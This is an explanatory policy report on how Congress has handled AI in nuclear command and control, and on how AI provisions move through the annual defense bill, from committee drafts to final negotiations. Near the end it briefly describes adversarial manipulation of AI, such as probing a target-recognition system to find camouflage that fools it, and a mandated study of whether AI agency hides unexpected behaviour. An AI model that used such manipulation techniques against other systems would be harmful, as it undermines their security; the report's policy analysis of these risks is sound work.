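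Lieu tried again in September with an amendment to the defense appropriations bill. *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (Lieu, 2023) returned to a ban on spending, but a narrower one than in April. It covered only money from that appropriations act and only the launch itself, and it left "meaningful human control" undefined. In less than five months he had proposed a permanent funding prohibition, a directive and a one-year spending limit, none of which Congress enacted.

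### Section 1638

A year later the House accepted the idea in a weaker form. Section 1627 of its fiscal 2025 bill declared it US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical decisions about nuclear weapons. The Senate's bill had nothing similar. The negotiators kept the House provision but replaced "human in the loop" with a requirement for "positive human actions", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024). The provision became section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, which passed the House 281–140 and the Senate 85–14.

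AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the official heading as "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence". A reader looking for a restriction could easily miss the section under that heading, and it begins with the possible benefits of AI. Congress finds that AI could help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, improve the computer models that scientists use to maintain nuclear warheads, and make military planning more efficient, which Congress connects with less collateral damage. Even in these uses, Congress adds, "particular care must be taken" not to put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.

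In the statement of policy that follows, Congress says the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the working of weapons systems, in the validation of communications from command authorities, or in "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when people carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

| | 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
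| Legal form | Funding prohibition, with a sense of Congress | Statement of policy, with a sense of Congress |
| Who is bound | Anyone spending federal money | No named official |
| Key words | "None of the funds" | "should not compromise" |
| Technology covered | Autonomous weapons systems, as the Pentagon defined them | Any use of AI that affects nuclear safeguards |
| What humans must do | Control the targets and the time, location and manner of use | Take "positive human actions" to execute the president's decision |
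| Choice of targets | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Uses of AI encouraged | None | Early warning, communications, planning, warhead modeling |
| If officials ignore it | Unlawful spending | Criticism |

The phrase "should not compromise" is weak in two ways. "Should" expresses what Congress thinks is right, whereas "shall" would have created a duty. "Compromise" is a matter of degree, and Congress did not say who decides when AI has compromised a safeguard, so in practice the Pentagon will. A member of Congress who disagrees can quote the section at a hearing but cannot point to a missed deadline or illegal spending.

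The negotiators' reference to positive action is more exact than "human in the loop", which people use for several degrees of involvement. A positive action is something a person does, as opposed to something they fail to prevent. A system that would launch unless an officer pressed a stop button would violate the principle, even if a human was watching throughout.

But section 1638 is narrower in one respect than the policy the executive branch already had. The Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, while section 1638 applies the principle only to executing them. Informing the president includes the early warning that shows whether an attack is under way, and Congress encouraged the use of AI for that work, asking only for care. The negotiators may have thought that a human in the loop at every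 stage would slow down the processing of warning data.

In another respect section 1638 is broader than the 2023 bill, because it names the validation of communications as a safeguard. Software that checks whether a launch order is genuine does not choose or attack targets, so it would not have been an autonomous weapons system under the bill. But if that software accepted a forged order, a missile crew could follow every procedure correctly while acting on a command the president never gave.

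### A system that only the 2023 bill would have barred

Suppose an enemy keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks that move every few hours. The Pentagon builds an AI system to find and destroy them. In a war, the president orders a nuclear strike on the missiles. Two officers authenticate the order and turn their keys, which activates the system. Over the next hour, with nobody reviewing the targets, it searches satellite images, classifies vehicles as missile launchers, assigns a warhead to each launcher and fires when it calculates that the chance of a hit is highest.

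The 2023 bill would have made it illegal to use federal money to operate this system. It is an autonomous weapons system because, once the officers activate it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Humans chose the general class of target, but they did not control which individual targets it struck, or when and where. If the system mistook a convoy of fuel trucks near a city for missile launchers, no one would have the chance to catch the mistake before the strike.

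The same system probably complies with section 1638. The president made the decision, and two officers took positive actions to execute it. The policy does not require a person to choose the targets. A critic could reasonably argue that turning the keys once, an hour before some of the launches, is too remote to count as a positive action for each of them. But if the Pentagon rejected that reading, section 1638 would not stop it from funding and using the system.

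### Encode's part in it

Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects" of section 1638. By its account, it worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts. It names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the provision's champions in Congress.

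Parts of Encode's claim fit the other records. Markey and Lieu had sponsored the 2023 bill. Jacobs, a California Democrat, sits on the House Armed Services Committee, and the provision came from the House. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's account of the negotiations does not mention Encode or any other outside group, but legislative summaries seldom identify who suggested a clause, so the omission is not evidence against the claim. Encode's involvement is plausible, but the only evidence of its importance is its own statement. The group also does not say which aspects it developed, so it is unclear whether it favored the change to "positive human actions" or had to accept it.

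Encode overstates the result. It calls section 1638 the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the 2022 review had already set a policy that covered it. In the same statement, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that there had been "zero laws" on the subject. Encode also says the measure ensures that final authorization remains "firmly under human control", but Congress declared that as a principle without creating any means to ensure it.

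The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, read even more into section 1638. Its *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the section as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", a term that the 2023 bill defined and Congress left out of section 1638. The group then called for extending the policy to every strategic decision about escalating a conflict. Extending section 1638 as written would give those decisions weaker protection than the group's description implies.

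### The Nuclear Posture Review and the Lima statement

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the sponsors of the 2023 bill quoted in their findings, pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the actions it covered. Officers had reason to follow it while it lasted because it came from the government that commands the nuclear forces, but a later president can replace it without Congress's approval. Section 1638 has no expiry date and only Congress can repeal it, but it gives no officer a specific duty.

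In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's article on the merged bill, *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities*, treats the Lima agreement and the new statement of policy as the same position. They are close, but the Lima agreement is about making the decision, while the statement's clause on positive human actions is about carrying it out.

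The House had passed its version of section 1638 that summer, before the Lima meeting, so the meeting was not the source of the clause. It may have made the clause easier to keep, because the negotiators released their text about three weeks later and few members would have wanted to remove a principle that China had just accepted. According to the Arms Control Association, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had already said in March 2024 that countries should keep relevant weapon systems "under human control at all times". Neither his speech nor the Lima statement is a treaty or provides a way to check what the other side has built.

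### Does the ban need to be a law?

One objection to a ban is that it would change nothing. Fox News reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the principle in Lieu's amendment. But the officials it cited were AI advisers at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and they were talking about tactical decisions, so the report is weak evidence. The Nuclear Posture Review supports the objection better.

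Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel who spent almost three decades in nuclear operations, and Adam Lowther, a deterrence scholar, made the fullest case against the bill in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*. They dismiss the danger as imaginary, which suggests the ban would do nothing, yet most of their article is about the harm it would do. Both complaints can be true only if the ban is redundant now but would become restrictive later. McGiffin and Lowther accept this when they say that the bill's goal is to stop the next president from changing the policy. The bill's sponsors could agree and see that as the reason to pass it.

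McGiffin and Lowther's most serious argument is that a president might not have time to respond to an attack. American planners once expected 30 minutes' warning of a Russian land-based missile and 15 minutes for one from a submarine, and new hypersonic weapons are harder to detect early. They suggest that the president could decide beforehand how to answer particular kinds of attack, and a computer system would then detect the attack and direct the response. They compare this to an advance medical directive, in which people record the treatment they would want if they became unable to speak. Their precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the early 1980s. When switched on, it launches missiles automatically if the forces lose contact with their leaders. They say it led the United States to shift its targeting away from the Soviet leadership.

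The 2023 bill would have blocked an American version of Perimeter, because no human would control the time of the launch. Such a system is at least in tension with Section 1638, because nobody would take a positive action at that point, unless government lawyers counted switching the system on as that action. So there is disagreement about whether a president may decide in advance and leave the rest to a machine.

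The medical comparison supports the ban more than intended. Doctors can confirm that a patient is unconscious before they follow a directive, but an automatic launch system would have to rely on sensors and communications that might be faulty or under attack, and no one could undo the result. The system would also be most likely to make a mistake in a crisis, when false warnings are easiest to believe.

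Under the bill, the Pentagon could still have used AI to process warning data faster or protect communications, as long as it did not let an autonomous weapon carry out the launch or choose the targets. McGiffin and Lowther therefore overstate what the bill covered when they warn that the ban would hold back automation across nuclear command and control, a network of more than 100 systems. If the 2023 wording left any doubt, Congress could copy the list of encouraged uses from section 1638 into a new ban.

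The remaining objections concern Russia and China. McGiffin and Lowther argue that deterrence works better when both countries are unsure what the United States would do, and that giving up an automated system in advance leaves them no reason to negotiate over their own. But Washington had already told them its policy in 2022, and Xi still agreed to the Lima statement two years later. That counts against the strongest version of the second argument but doesn't refute it, because China gave up very little by agreeing and Russia was not involved. In talks on a binding agreement with inspections, American negotiators might well want something to offer.

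Supporters of a statute reply that a policy can change quickly. The Arms Control Association calls assurances like the one in the Nuclear Posture Review helpful but insufficient. A president could withdraw such an assurance with a signature, and because much nuclear guidance is classified, the public might not learn of it. Repealing a statute would require majorities in both chambers of Congress and normally 60 votes in the Senate.

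This protection would do more to restrain what the Pentagon builds than to restrain a president who already has an automated launch system. Building such a system would take years of budget requests, contracts and tests, and at each stage officials would have to explain why they were buying something the law forbade them to use. In a crisis, no court could rule on a launch order in the minutes available, and a president might claim that the power to command the armed forces overrides the ban.

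### The fiscal 2027 text and Gillibrand's bill

The fiscal 2026 act did not ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. Its section 1061 only requires notice when the Pentagon waives its review of autonomous weapons, and senators were still proposing a nuclear prohibition in June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, not yet law in early December, would bar the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association describes the clause as categorical and connects it to the 2023 effort by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The clause is far stronger than section 1638 because it is a prohibition, but it is narrower than the 2023 bill because it does not cover the selection of targets.

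Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had covered target selection in S. 4656, which she introduced on June 2, eight days before the committee finished its draft. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), provides that the Pentagon "may not" use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute its launch or detonation. The 2023 sponsors would have allowed AI to help choose targets if humans kept meaningful control, but Gillibrand's ban has no such exception. Read literally, it could stop planners from using AI to suggest targets even if officers then checked every one.

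The committee may have withheld its support on this point because of that breadth. In section 1638, Congress had encouraged AI in military planning partly to reduce collateral damage, and choosing targets is a large part of nuclear planning. Some advocates of human control also draw the line elsewhere. The Center for AI Policy wrote in 2024 that AI might be able to select an appropriate target but should never decide whether to start a war. It was discussing military AI in general, but the committee's clause makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons.

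A separate section of Gillibrand's bill lists AI for nuclear target selection and launch, which the bill forbids, among the "high-consequence" uses that the Pentagon may deploy only after testing, legal review and written approval from a senior official. The department would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying AI for such a use. An approval process makes little sense for a forbidden use. It would have more effect on other nuclear uses of AI, because the bill's definition of high-consequence uses also mentions nuclear command, control and communications. The Pentagon could then have to test and approve an AI early-warning system before relying on it. Neither the 2023 bill nor the committee's launch clause addresses the risk from such systems.

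The hypothetical system that hunts missile trucks would be illegal under S. 4656 because it selects nuclear targets. Under the committee's clause, its legality depends on what counts as the "decision to initiate the launch". If that decision is the president's original order, a human made it and the system is allowed. If firing each missile is a separate decision, the AI makes those decisions and the system is banned. The House–Senate negotiators could settle this by defining the decision or by adding the 2023 bill's language on target selection.

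## How AI proposals get into the bill, shown by the fiscal 2024 act

Lieu's 2023 amendment on nuclear launches probably never came up for debate, but Congress put a whole subtitle on AI into that year's act. Most of it came from the two committees' drafts. The rest came from a bundle of amendments that Senate leaders had agreed on in advance. A sponsor can add text to the defense bill at six points:

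| Entry point | Who controls it | When it closes | Debate | Chance of reaching the final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee draft | The subcommittee's chair | Before the subcommittee meets, usually in spring | Little, unless someone tries to remove the text | Good |
| Full committee chair's draft | The chair, who later negotiates the final bill | Shortly before the full markup | The same | Good |
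| Committee amendment | The chair, then a committee majority | At the markup | Often under a minute | Good if nobody objects, poor after a party-line vote |
| House floor amendment | The Rules Committee | At a filing deadline before the floor debate | Ten minutes alone, or a share of 40 in a block | Uncertain |
| Senate bundle | Committee leaders of both parties, and any senator who objects | When the leaders file it | Almost none | Fair |
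| Late insertion | Party leaders and the heads of the armed services committees | When the negotiators release their text | No amendments allowed | Near certain, once the text is in |

The last column is a rough judgment, drawn mostly from what happened in 2023.

### In committee

The best place for a proposal is a committee chair's draft, because opponents then need a majority to remove it. The Pentagon uses this route, and periodically sends the committees packages of legislation it wants, according to the Congressional Research Service. Advocacy groups do the same on a smaller scale. They need to start before drafting begins, and it helps to bring a finished paragraph of legal text that stays within the committee's jurisdiction.

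Once the draft is out, members can offer amendments at the markup. For fiscal 2024, the House committee considered more than 760 amendments and adopted 731, according to a booklet from the office of Rep. Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican. The Senate committee adopted a smaller share, 286 of about 445.

In June 2026 the House committee dealt with about 900 amendments in 14 hours, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That averages less than a minute each, and most got far less because members spent the last few hours on a handful of heated arguments, including one over Army bases named after Confederates.

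Members keep up this pace by voting on amendments in blocks. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023) lists one block from June 2023, which included Representative Andy Kim's requirement that the Pentagon brief Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. The one-line description refers to "legal autonomous weapons systems", presumably meaning lethal ones. Despite the error, the requirement became law that December.

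At this stage, an advocacy group needs a committee member to offer its text, preferably with a cosponsor from the other party. Provisions that pass narrowly are often dropped later. The committee voted 29–27 in 2026 to restore the bases' newer names, but a similar provision in the House's fiscal 2026 bill had failed to reach the final act.

### On the floor and after it

For fiscal 2024 the House Rules Committee allowed about 370 of the more than 1,500 floor amendments it received, and the House adopted 352 of those. A group that wants a floor amendment therefore has to persuade the Rules Committee's majority, and persuading the rest of the House matters much less.

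According to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the fiscal 2027 debate allowed up to ten minutes for a single amendment and up to 40 for a block. The first block held more than 70 amendments and passed by voice vote, so individual votes were not recorded. Its AI amendments would require a report on AI-powered attacks and scams against the military, a strategy for spreading AI through the Pentagon and its suppliers, and public summaries of the department's reports on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The same block included an unrelated amendment that would require the Pentagon to buy domestically grown cut flowers.

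Text from the House floor often has no counterpart in the Senate's bill. In 2023 the House voted to make the Pentagon certify that it had issued guidance on coordinating its AI offices, as congressional auditors had recommended. The requirement was apparently added on the floor, since *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) does not list it in the House committee's text. It is not in the AI subtitle that Congress enacted.

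Any senator can object to a floor amendment, so Senate leaders bundle amendments with broad support into managers' packages. Each committee's leaders first review the amendments in their area. Senators proposed 944 amendments in 2023 and adopted 121. Of those adopted, 99 were uncontroversial amendments in two managers' packages, according to MeriTalk's *Inside the Senate NDAA*. Advocates have to satisfy both parties' staff on every relevant committee, which tends to favor studies and pilot programs.

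A bundle of amendments can matter even if the Senate never votes on it. In September 2024, Senator Jack Reed filed a package of 93 amendments to a bill the Senate did not pass. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's leaders said the package and their own draft would be the basis for talks with the House.

Party leaders can still add text while the negotiators finish the bill. In December 2023 they added a four-month extension of Section 702, an expiring foreign-surveillance law. Two years later they tried and failed to add a measure overriding state AI laws. Few advocacy groups have the access to ask for additions this late, and most spend these weeks defending text that is already in the bill.

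Members cannot amend the final text. In 2023 the House also took it up under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 310–118, so the bill would have failed if 25 supporters had switched sides. With a margin that narrow, leaders have a reason to leave out anything a powerful chair opposes.

### One chairman's objection

The waiver letters described earlier protect other committees' jurisdiction during the House markup. The chairs of those committees can also object during the final negotiations, and in 2023 one of them defeated a measure that the Senate had adopted by 91 votes to 6.

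The measure, section 1085 of the Senate bill, would have required American companies to notify the government before investing in Chinese semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and other advanced technology. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, sponsored it. In the House, the Financial Services Committee has jurisdiction over investment rules, and its chairman, Patrick McHenry, preferred to sanction individual Chinese companies.

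On November 29, 2023, McHenry and six of his subcommittee chairs wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). They pointed out that section 1085 had been referred to their committee and argued that under it Americans would lose their seats on the boards of Chinese technology companies, and with them a source of influence and intelligence. They asked the negotiators to consider their own sanctions bill, which the committee had passed unanimously.

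Two other Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul of Foreign Affairs and Mike Gallagher of the select committee on China, wanted the investment measure. Speaker Mike Johnson kept it out of the bill and told the chairmen to settle their differences early the next year, according to Bloomberg News' *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023). Andy Barr, one of the letter's signers, expected the negotiators to drop every financial-services provision, including cryptocurrency bills that McHenry wanted.

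Roll Call's *China hawks prep tech investment screening measure* (2024) noted that McHenry's coming retirement might improve the measure's chances. Congress later enacted investment controls through the fiscal 2026 act. The version Senator Cornyn's office describes is stronger, because it lets the Treasury prohibit some investments as well as require notice of them. McHenry's departure cannot fully explain why the controls passed, because the new Financial Services chairman, French Hill, had also signed the 2023 letter.

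Proposals aimed more directly at AI risk can run into the same problem. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed a floor amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, that would let companies share information about certain AI security risks, and coordinate strategies to reduce them, without breaking antitrust law. The exemption appears under the heading "Collaboration on frontier model risks". Because the Judiciary Committee handles antitrust, an advocate for such a clause would do well to approach that committee before the armed services committees.

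### What happened to the 2023 AI proposals

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young wrote the best-known AI amendments of 2023. The four were also hosting AI briefings for senators that summer. According to the Congressional Record (2023), Schumer told the Senate on July 18 that their text was in the first managers' package, which had 21 amendments from each party and nine bipartisan ones. He called their text a set of "early initial steps".

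DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* describes all four amendments. The table also includes the proposals from the two committees' drafts that ended up in the AI subtitle. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, records which chamber each proposal came from.

| Proposal | Where it entered | Outcome |
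|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finding flaws in AI models | Senate bundle | Section 1542 |
| Study of weaknesses in military AI | Senate bundle | Section 1545 |
| Report on data sharing in the Pentagon | Senate bundle | Not in the AI subtitle |
| Reports from five financial regulators on what they don't know about AI | Senate bundle | Apparently dropped |
| Competition to detect and watermark AI-generated content | Senate committee | Section 1543 |
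| New AI plans and guidance | Senate committee | Section 1544 |
| Process for checking that military AI works responsibly | House committee | Merged into section 1544 |
| Higher and longer spending authority for the Pentagon's AI office | House committee | Section 1541, without the increase |

Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023) does not include the financial regulators' reports in its list of AI provisions. The negotiators probably removed the reports along with the other financial-services provisions. If so, a harmless request for information failed because of a dispute about investment in China.

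As enacted, section 1542 of U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) gave the Pentagon's chief AI officer 180 days, until June 19, 2024, to develop a "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The program covers large general-purpose models that the department is building into its operations. The officer "shall" develop the program but only "may" carry it out, and another clause confirms that the department doesn't have to run it, so the officer could comply by only writing a plan.

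Section 1545 more directly addresses concerns about advanced AI. It gave the secretary of defense a year to study the privacy, security and accuracy of military AI. The study had to cover how several AI systems interact, and whether giving systems more "agency", or freedom to act on their own, makes new and unexpected behavior harder to detect. It also had to identify gaps in research that the Pentagon was not adequately funding. The Senate version assigned the study to the chief AI officer, working with the Energy Department, the White House science office and others. The final version made the secretary responsible and dropped the list of partners.

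Congress put its strongest language in section 1544. The Pentagon had 120 days to set up a process for testing its AI against a framework based on its principles for responsible AI, and for fixing whatever failed. If the fixes did not work, the department had to stop using the technology until they did. But the chief AI officer chooses the framework, and few systems would fail a lenient one. The section also assigned 14 other tasks for the same short period, such as securing AI models against tampering, reducing bias and making commercial language models available on classified networks.

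Section 1543 required the Pentagon to open a prize competition by September 17, 2024, for tools that identify AI-generated content or mark it with its origin. The authority to run the competition expired at the end of 2025. Section 1541 moved the expiration of the AI office's power to sign its own contracts from 2025 to 2029. The House also wanted to raise the office's annual limit from $75 million to $125 million, but the final text left out the increase.

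None of this regulated AI companies outside their work for the Pentagon. The four senators' amendments all called for officials to study, report or plan, which helps explain how they got into a package that needed unanimous consent. Schumer's position as majority leader did not protect more ambitious text in the same package. Negotiators kept the collection of government records in his amendment on unidentified anomalous phenomena but removed the independent review board, according to U.S. Congress' *FY24 NDAA Conference Report* (2023).

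Members handled biosecurity separately from AI. The House voted to ban spending the bill's money on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or contagious, and to require an updated national biodefense strategy that covered catastrophic threats. It also voted to stop federal agencies from buying from certain foreign biotechnology companies, such as China's BGI. Congress did not enact the purchasing ban that year, and its supporters soon reintroduced the idea as a separate bill, the BIOSECURE Act. Judging by CSET's descriptions, no biotechnology provision in either chamber's bill addressed the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

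### Checking a claim of credit

Advocacy groups have good reason to claim some credit for whatever passes, since donors want results and congressional offices rarely contradict a friendly press release. But some statements that look like such claims only praise the provisions, and should not be counted as claims of authorship. For example, when the fiscal 2024 act passed, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* praised the bug bounty and the watermarking competition.

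The earliest version of a clause is the place to start when checking a group's claim to have originated it. The watermarking competition was in the Senate committee's text by July 11, 2023, so a group that took up the issue in September could have helped defend the competition but not originated it. A group's claim is stronger if it published similar wording before the first draft, especially if the wording is unusual. Shared use of common phrases such as "responsible AI" is almost no evidence.

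A separate bill that matches an NDAA provision did not necessarily come first. The bug bounty also exists as U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), but a senator introduced that bill on July 26, eight days after Schumer announced that the bug bounty amendment was already in the NDAA package.

Summaries can also be wrong about where a provision came from. Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm, says that both chambers' bills contained the bug bounty, while CSET and Kaushik and colleagues found it only in the Senate's. Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* describes how the Senate, after passing its own bill, put the same text into the House's bill, H.R. 2670. From then on, two different texts had the same bill number, which may have caused the mistake. Comparing the versions by date avoids it.

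Lobbying disclosures provide a little more evidence. Organizations that spend above a threshold on lobbying must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, who lobbied, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. A group's claim to have influenced a provision is harder to believe if it reported no work on the NDAA before the text appeared, although small groups may fall below the threshold. The reports do not have to name the clause or the members involved. At best, they could show that Encode was lobbying on the defense bill while Congress wrote section 1638, but not that Congress used Encode's wording. The best evidence of that is a statement from the sponsor's office or a dated draft.

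### Secrecy and its defenders

These checks are hardest to apply to text from the Senate committee, because its markups are closed. An outsider reading the published bill usually cannot tell whether a clause came from the chair, another senator's amendment or the Pentagon. The text of bundles is public, but members cast one vote on dozens of subjects, so voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a particular AI clause. When the final bill reached the House in December 2023, Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited a House rule that every bill must state a single purpose and asked what this bill's purpose was, according to the Congressional Record.

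The committees defend their process. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Final Text Summary of the National Defense Authorization Act* calls it "an example of how Congress should function". Hal Rogers's booklet notes that in 2023 the bill followed regular order for the first time in two years, with 71 House members and 25 senators appointed to the conference and an open meeting on November 29, the date of McHenry's letter. But the Speaker's decision on the investment measure, which the press was reporting within two days, came from private talks among a few Republicans.

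A better defense is that little would pass otherwise. According to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023), the fiscal 2024 act was Congress's only successful effort that year to make new AI policy. If each of the 352 amendments the House adopted had needed its own debate and recorded vote, they would have taken almost 59 hours, even at ten minutes each. Leaders would have cut most of them, and a study of military AI would have been easy to drop.

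That argument is persuasive for studies and pilot programs that hardly anyone opposes. It is much less persuasive for a contested proposal added late, which leaders may put in the defense bill because it would lose an open vote. It also doesn't justify all of the Senate committee's secrecy. Some of the committee's discussions are classified, but it could publish the unclassified amendments it adopts, with their sponsors' names, without slowing the bill down.

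## How negotiators keep, weaken or drop a provision, shown by the fiscal 2025 act

By late autumn, the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee make most of the remaining decisions about a defense bill. For fiscal 2025, these four were Republican Mike Rogers and Democrat Adam Smith in the House, and Democrat Jack Reed and Republican Roger Wicker in the Senate. Their final text included a few provisions on the security of advanced AI. That December, party leaders tried and failed to add a larger package on civilian AI.

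### Negotiating without a conference committee

A formal conference can begin only after both chambers have passed a version of the same bill. In June 2024 the House passed its version, 217–199, but the Senate never voted on its committee's draft, so the four leaders negotiated directly. They worked mainly from those two texts but also considered proposals that members of both parties had filed in either chamber, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC and HASC Release Text of FY25 NDAA Agreement*.

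Committee staff settle the easier differences and leave the rest to the four leaders. Other committees and party leaders also have a say, as they did over the investment measure in 2023. Some committees negotiate a whole division of the act themselves. The sixth of the fiscal 2025 act's seven divisions, for example, is the yearly law for the intelligence agencies. The two chambers' intelligence committees negotiated the fiscal 2026 equivalent with each other, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

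Direct talks give the leaders more freedom than a formal conference would. Conferees are not normally supposed to add subjects that neither chamber passed, and a majority of the conferees from each chamber must sign the result. Neither rule applies when the leaders write the agreement as an ordinary amendment to another bill.

In 2024 the leaders negotiating the act used H.R. 5009, an unrelated wildlife bill that both chambers had already passed. The House only had to add the defense text and send the bill back, and the Senate only had to agree. The leaders released their text on Saturday, December 7. The House approved it on December 11, and the Senate accepted it without changes on December 18, as the Congressional Research Service records. A senator could in theory have proposed an amendment, but passing it would have sent the bill back to the House a week before Christmas.

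### What can happen to a provision

| Outcome | What the negotiators do | Example from the fiscal 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Keep one chamber's provision, perhaps with technical edits | New duties for the Pentagon's AI council (section 225) |
| Adopted with changes | Keep the provision but alter what it requires | The National Security Agency's AI Security Center (section 6504) |
| Turned into a study | Order officials to consider something instead of doing it | A center for AI-enabled weapons (section 1534) |
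| Moved to report language | Put the request in the explanatory statement and not in the law | Possibly a briefing on hiring AI specialists |
| Dropped | Leave it out | Procedures for reporting AI dangers to the government |

A provision is safest when both chambers have proposed something like it. In 2024 both bills had text on defining the Pentagon's AI workforce, and a version of it became section 221, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024). On AI and biotechnology, the Senate bill had a pilot program, while the House wanted a plan for secure computers for testing AI models trained on biological data. The negotiators kept the pilot program. When only one chamber has proposed something, its negotiators have to persuade the other side to support it, or at least not to object.

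Negotiators often compromise by requiring a study, which gives the sponsor a section in the law without imposing the duty that opponents object to. A Senate amendment would have required the Pentagon to set up a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the final text instead let the defense secretary decide whether the department should have one. Akin Gump's summary says the section requires the department to establish the center, but only the Senate's version did.

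Negotiators similarly weakened the proposal on American investment in Chinese technology, which McHenry had blocked a year earlier. The fiscal 2025 act did not restrict such investment, Axios reported, but Congress ordered the Pentagon to submit a plan for monitoring it.

Requests in report language are easy to miss. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the act lists a briefing on "lateral entry" programs, which would bring experienced AI specialists into the military above the usual starting ranks. A list of the act's AI provisions from ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA database, includes no matching section, so the request may be in the explanatory statement.

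### How to trace a provision

To find out what the negotiators did to a provision, a reader compares each chamber's bill, the joint explanatory statement and the final law.

A distinctive phrase is a more reliable way to trace a provision through the bills than its section number, which can change between drafts. For example, section 1627 of the House's fiscal 2025 bill, on AI and nuclear weapons, became section 1638 of the act. It also helps to search bills from other committees, since some become divisions of the defense act.

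The explanatory statement normally has an entry for each provision in dispute. Each entry describes the provision, notes whether the other chamber had anything similar, and records whether the agreement includes it, includes it with changes or leaves it out. In formal conferences, the negotiators have traditionally written that a chamber "recedes" when it gives up its position. The statement shows what the negotiators decided, but it seldom gives their reasons.

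The negotiators published the statement for fiscal 2025 in the Congressional Record of December 10, 2024. U.S. Congress' *Servicemember quality of life improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a 1,372-page House committee print from January 2025, combines the statement with the text of the law. The merged text had first appeared as Rules Committee Print 118-52, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and early news coverage may link to that version.

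A provision can keep its title in the final text but lose most of its contents, so it helps to check the verb, the official who must act, the deadline, the definitions and any clause that lets the duty end.

### The AI Security Center, from Senate bill to law

The fiscal 2025 act includes a provision on the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified networks. The provision's text came from the intelligence committees, so a reader who searched only the armed services committees' bills could miss where it started.

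The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed the AI center in section 505 of S. 4443, its yearly intelligence bill. The committee's leaders, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Marco Rubio, then filed the whole bill as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The amendment appears in the Congressional Record (2024) for July 11, and they filed it again in the pages for July 31. The House had no equivalent. The contents list of its own intelligence bill, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), includes a report on biotechnology and a study of research security, but no AI center.

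ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) has the full Senate text. The NSA's director would have had 90 days to establish the center and give it four specific jobs:

- run a "research test bed", a secure computing environment where companies and universities could study the security of AI systems at a subsidized price
- develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence"
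- promote secure ways of adopting AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems
- coordinate with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models

Counter-artificial intelligence means finding out how an AI system behaves, or how to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. For example, an enemy might test a target-recognition system repeatedly to learn which paint pattern hides a tank from it. The same definition is in S. 4230, a separate Senate bill from the same Congress. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so S. 4230 came first, and a reader could trace the phrase back to it.

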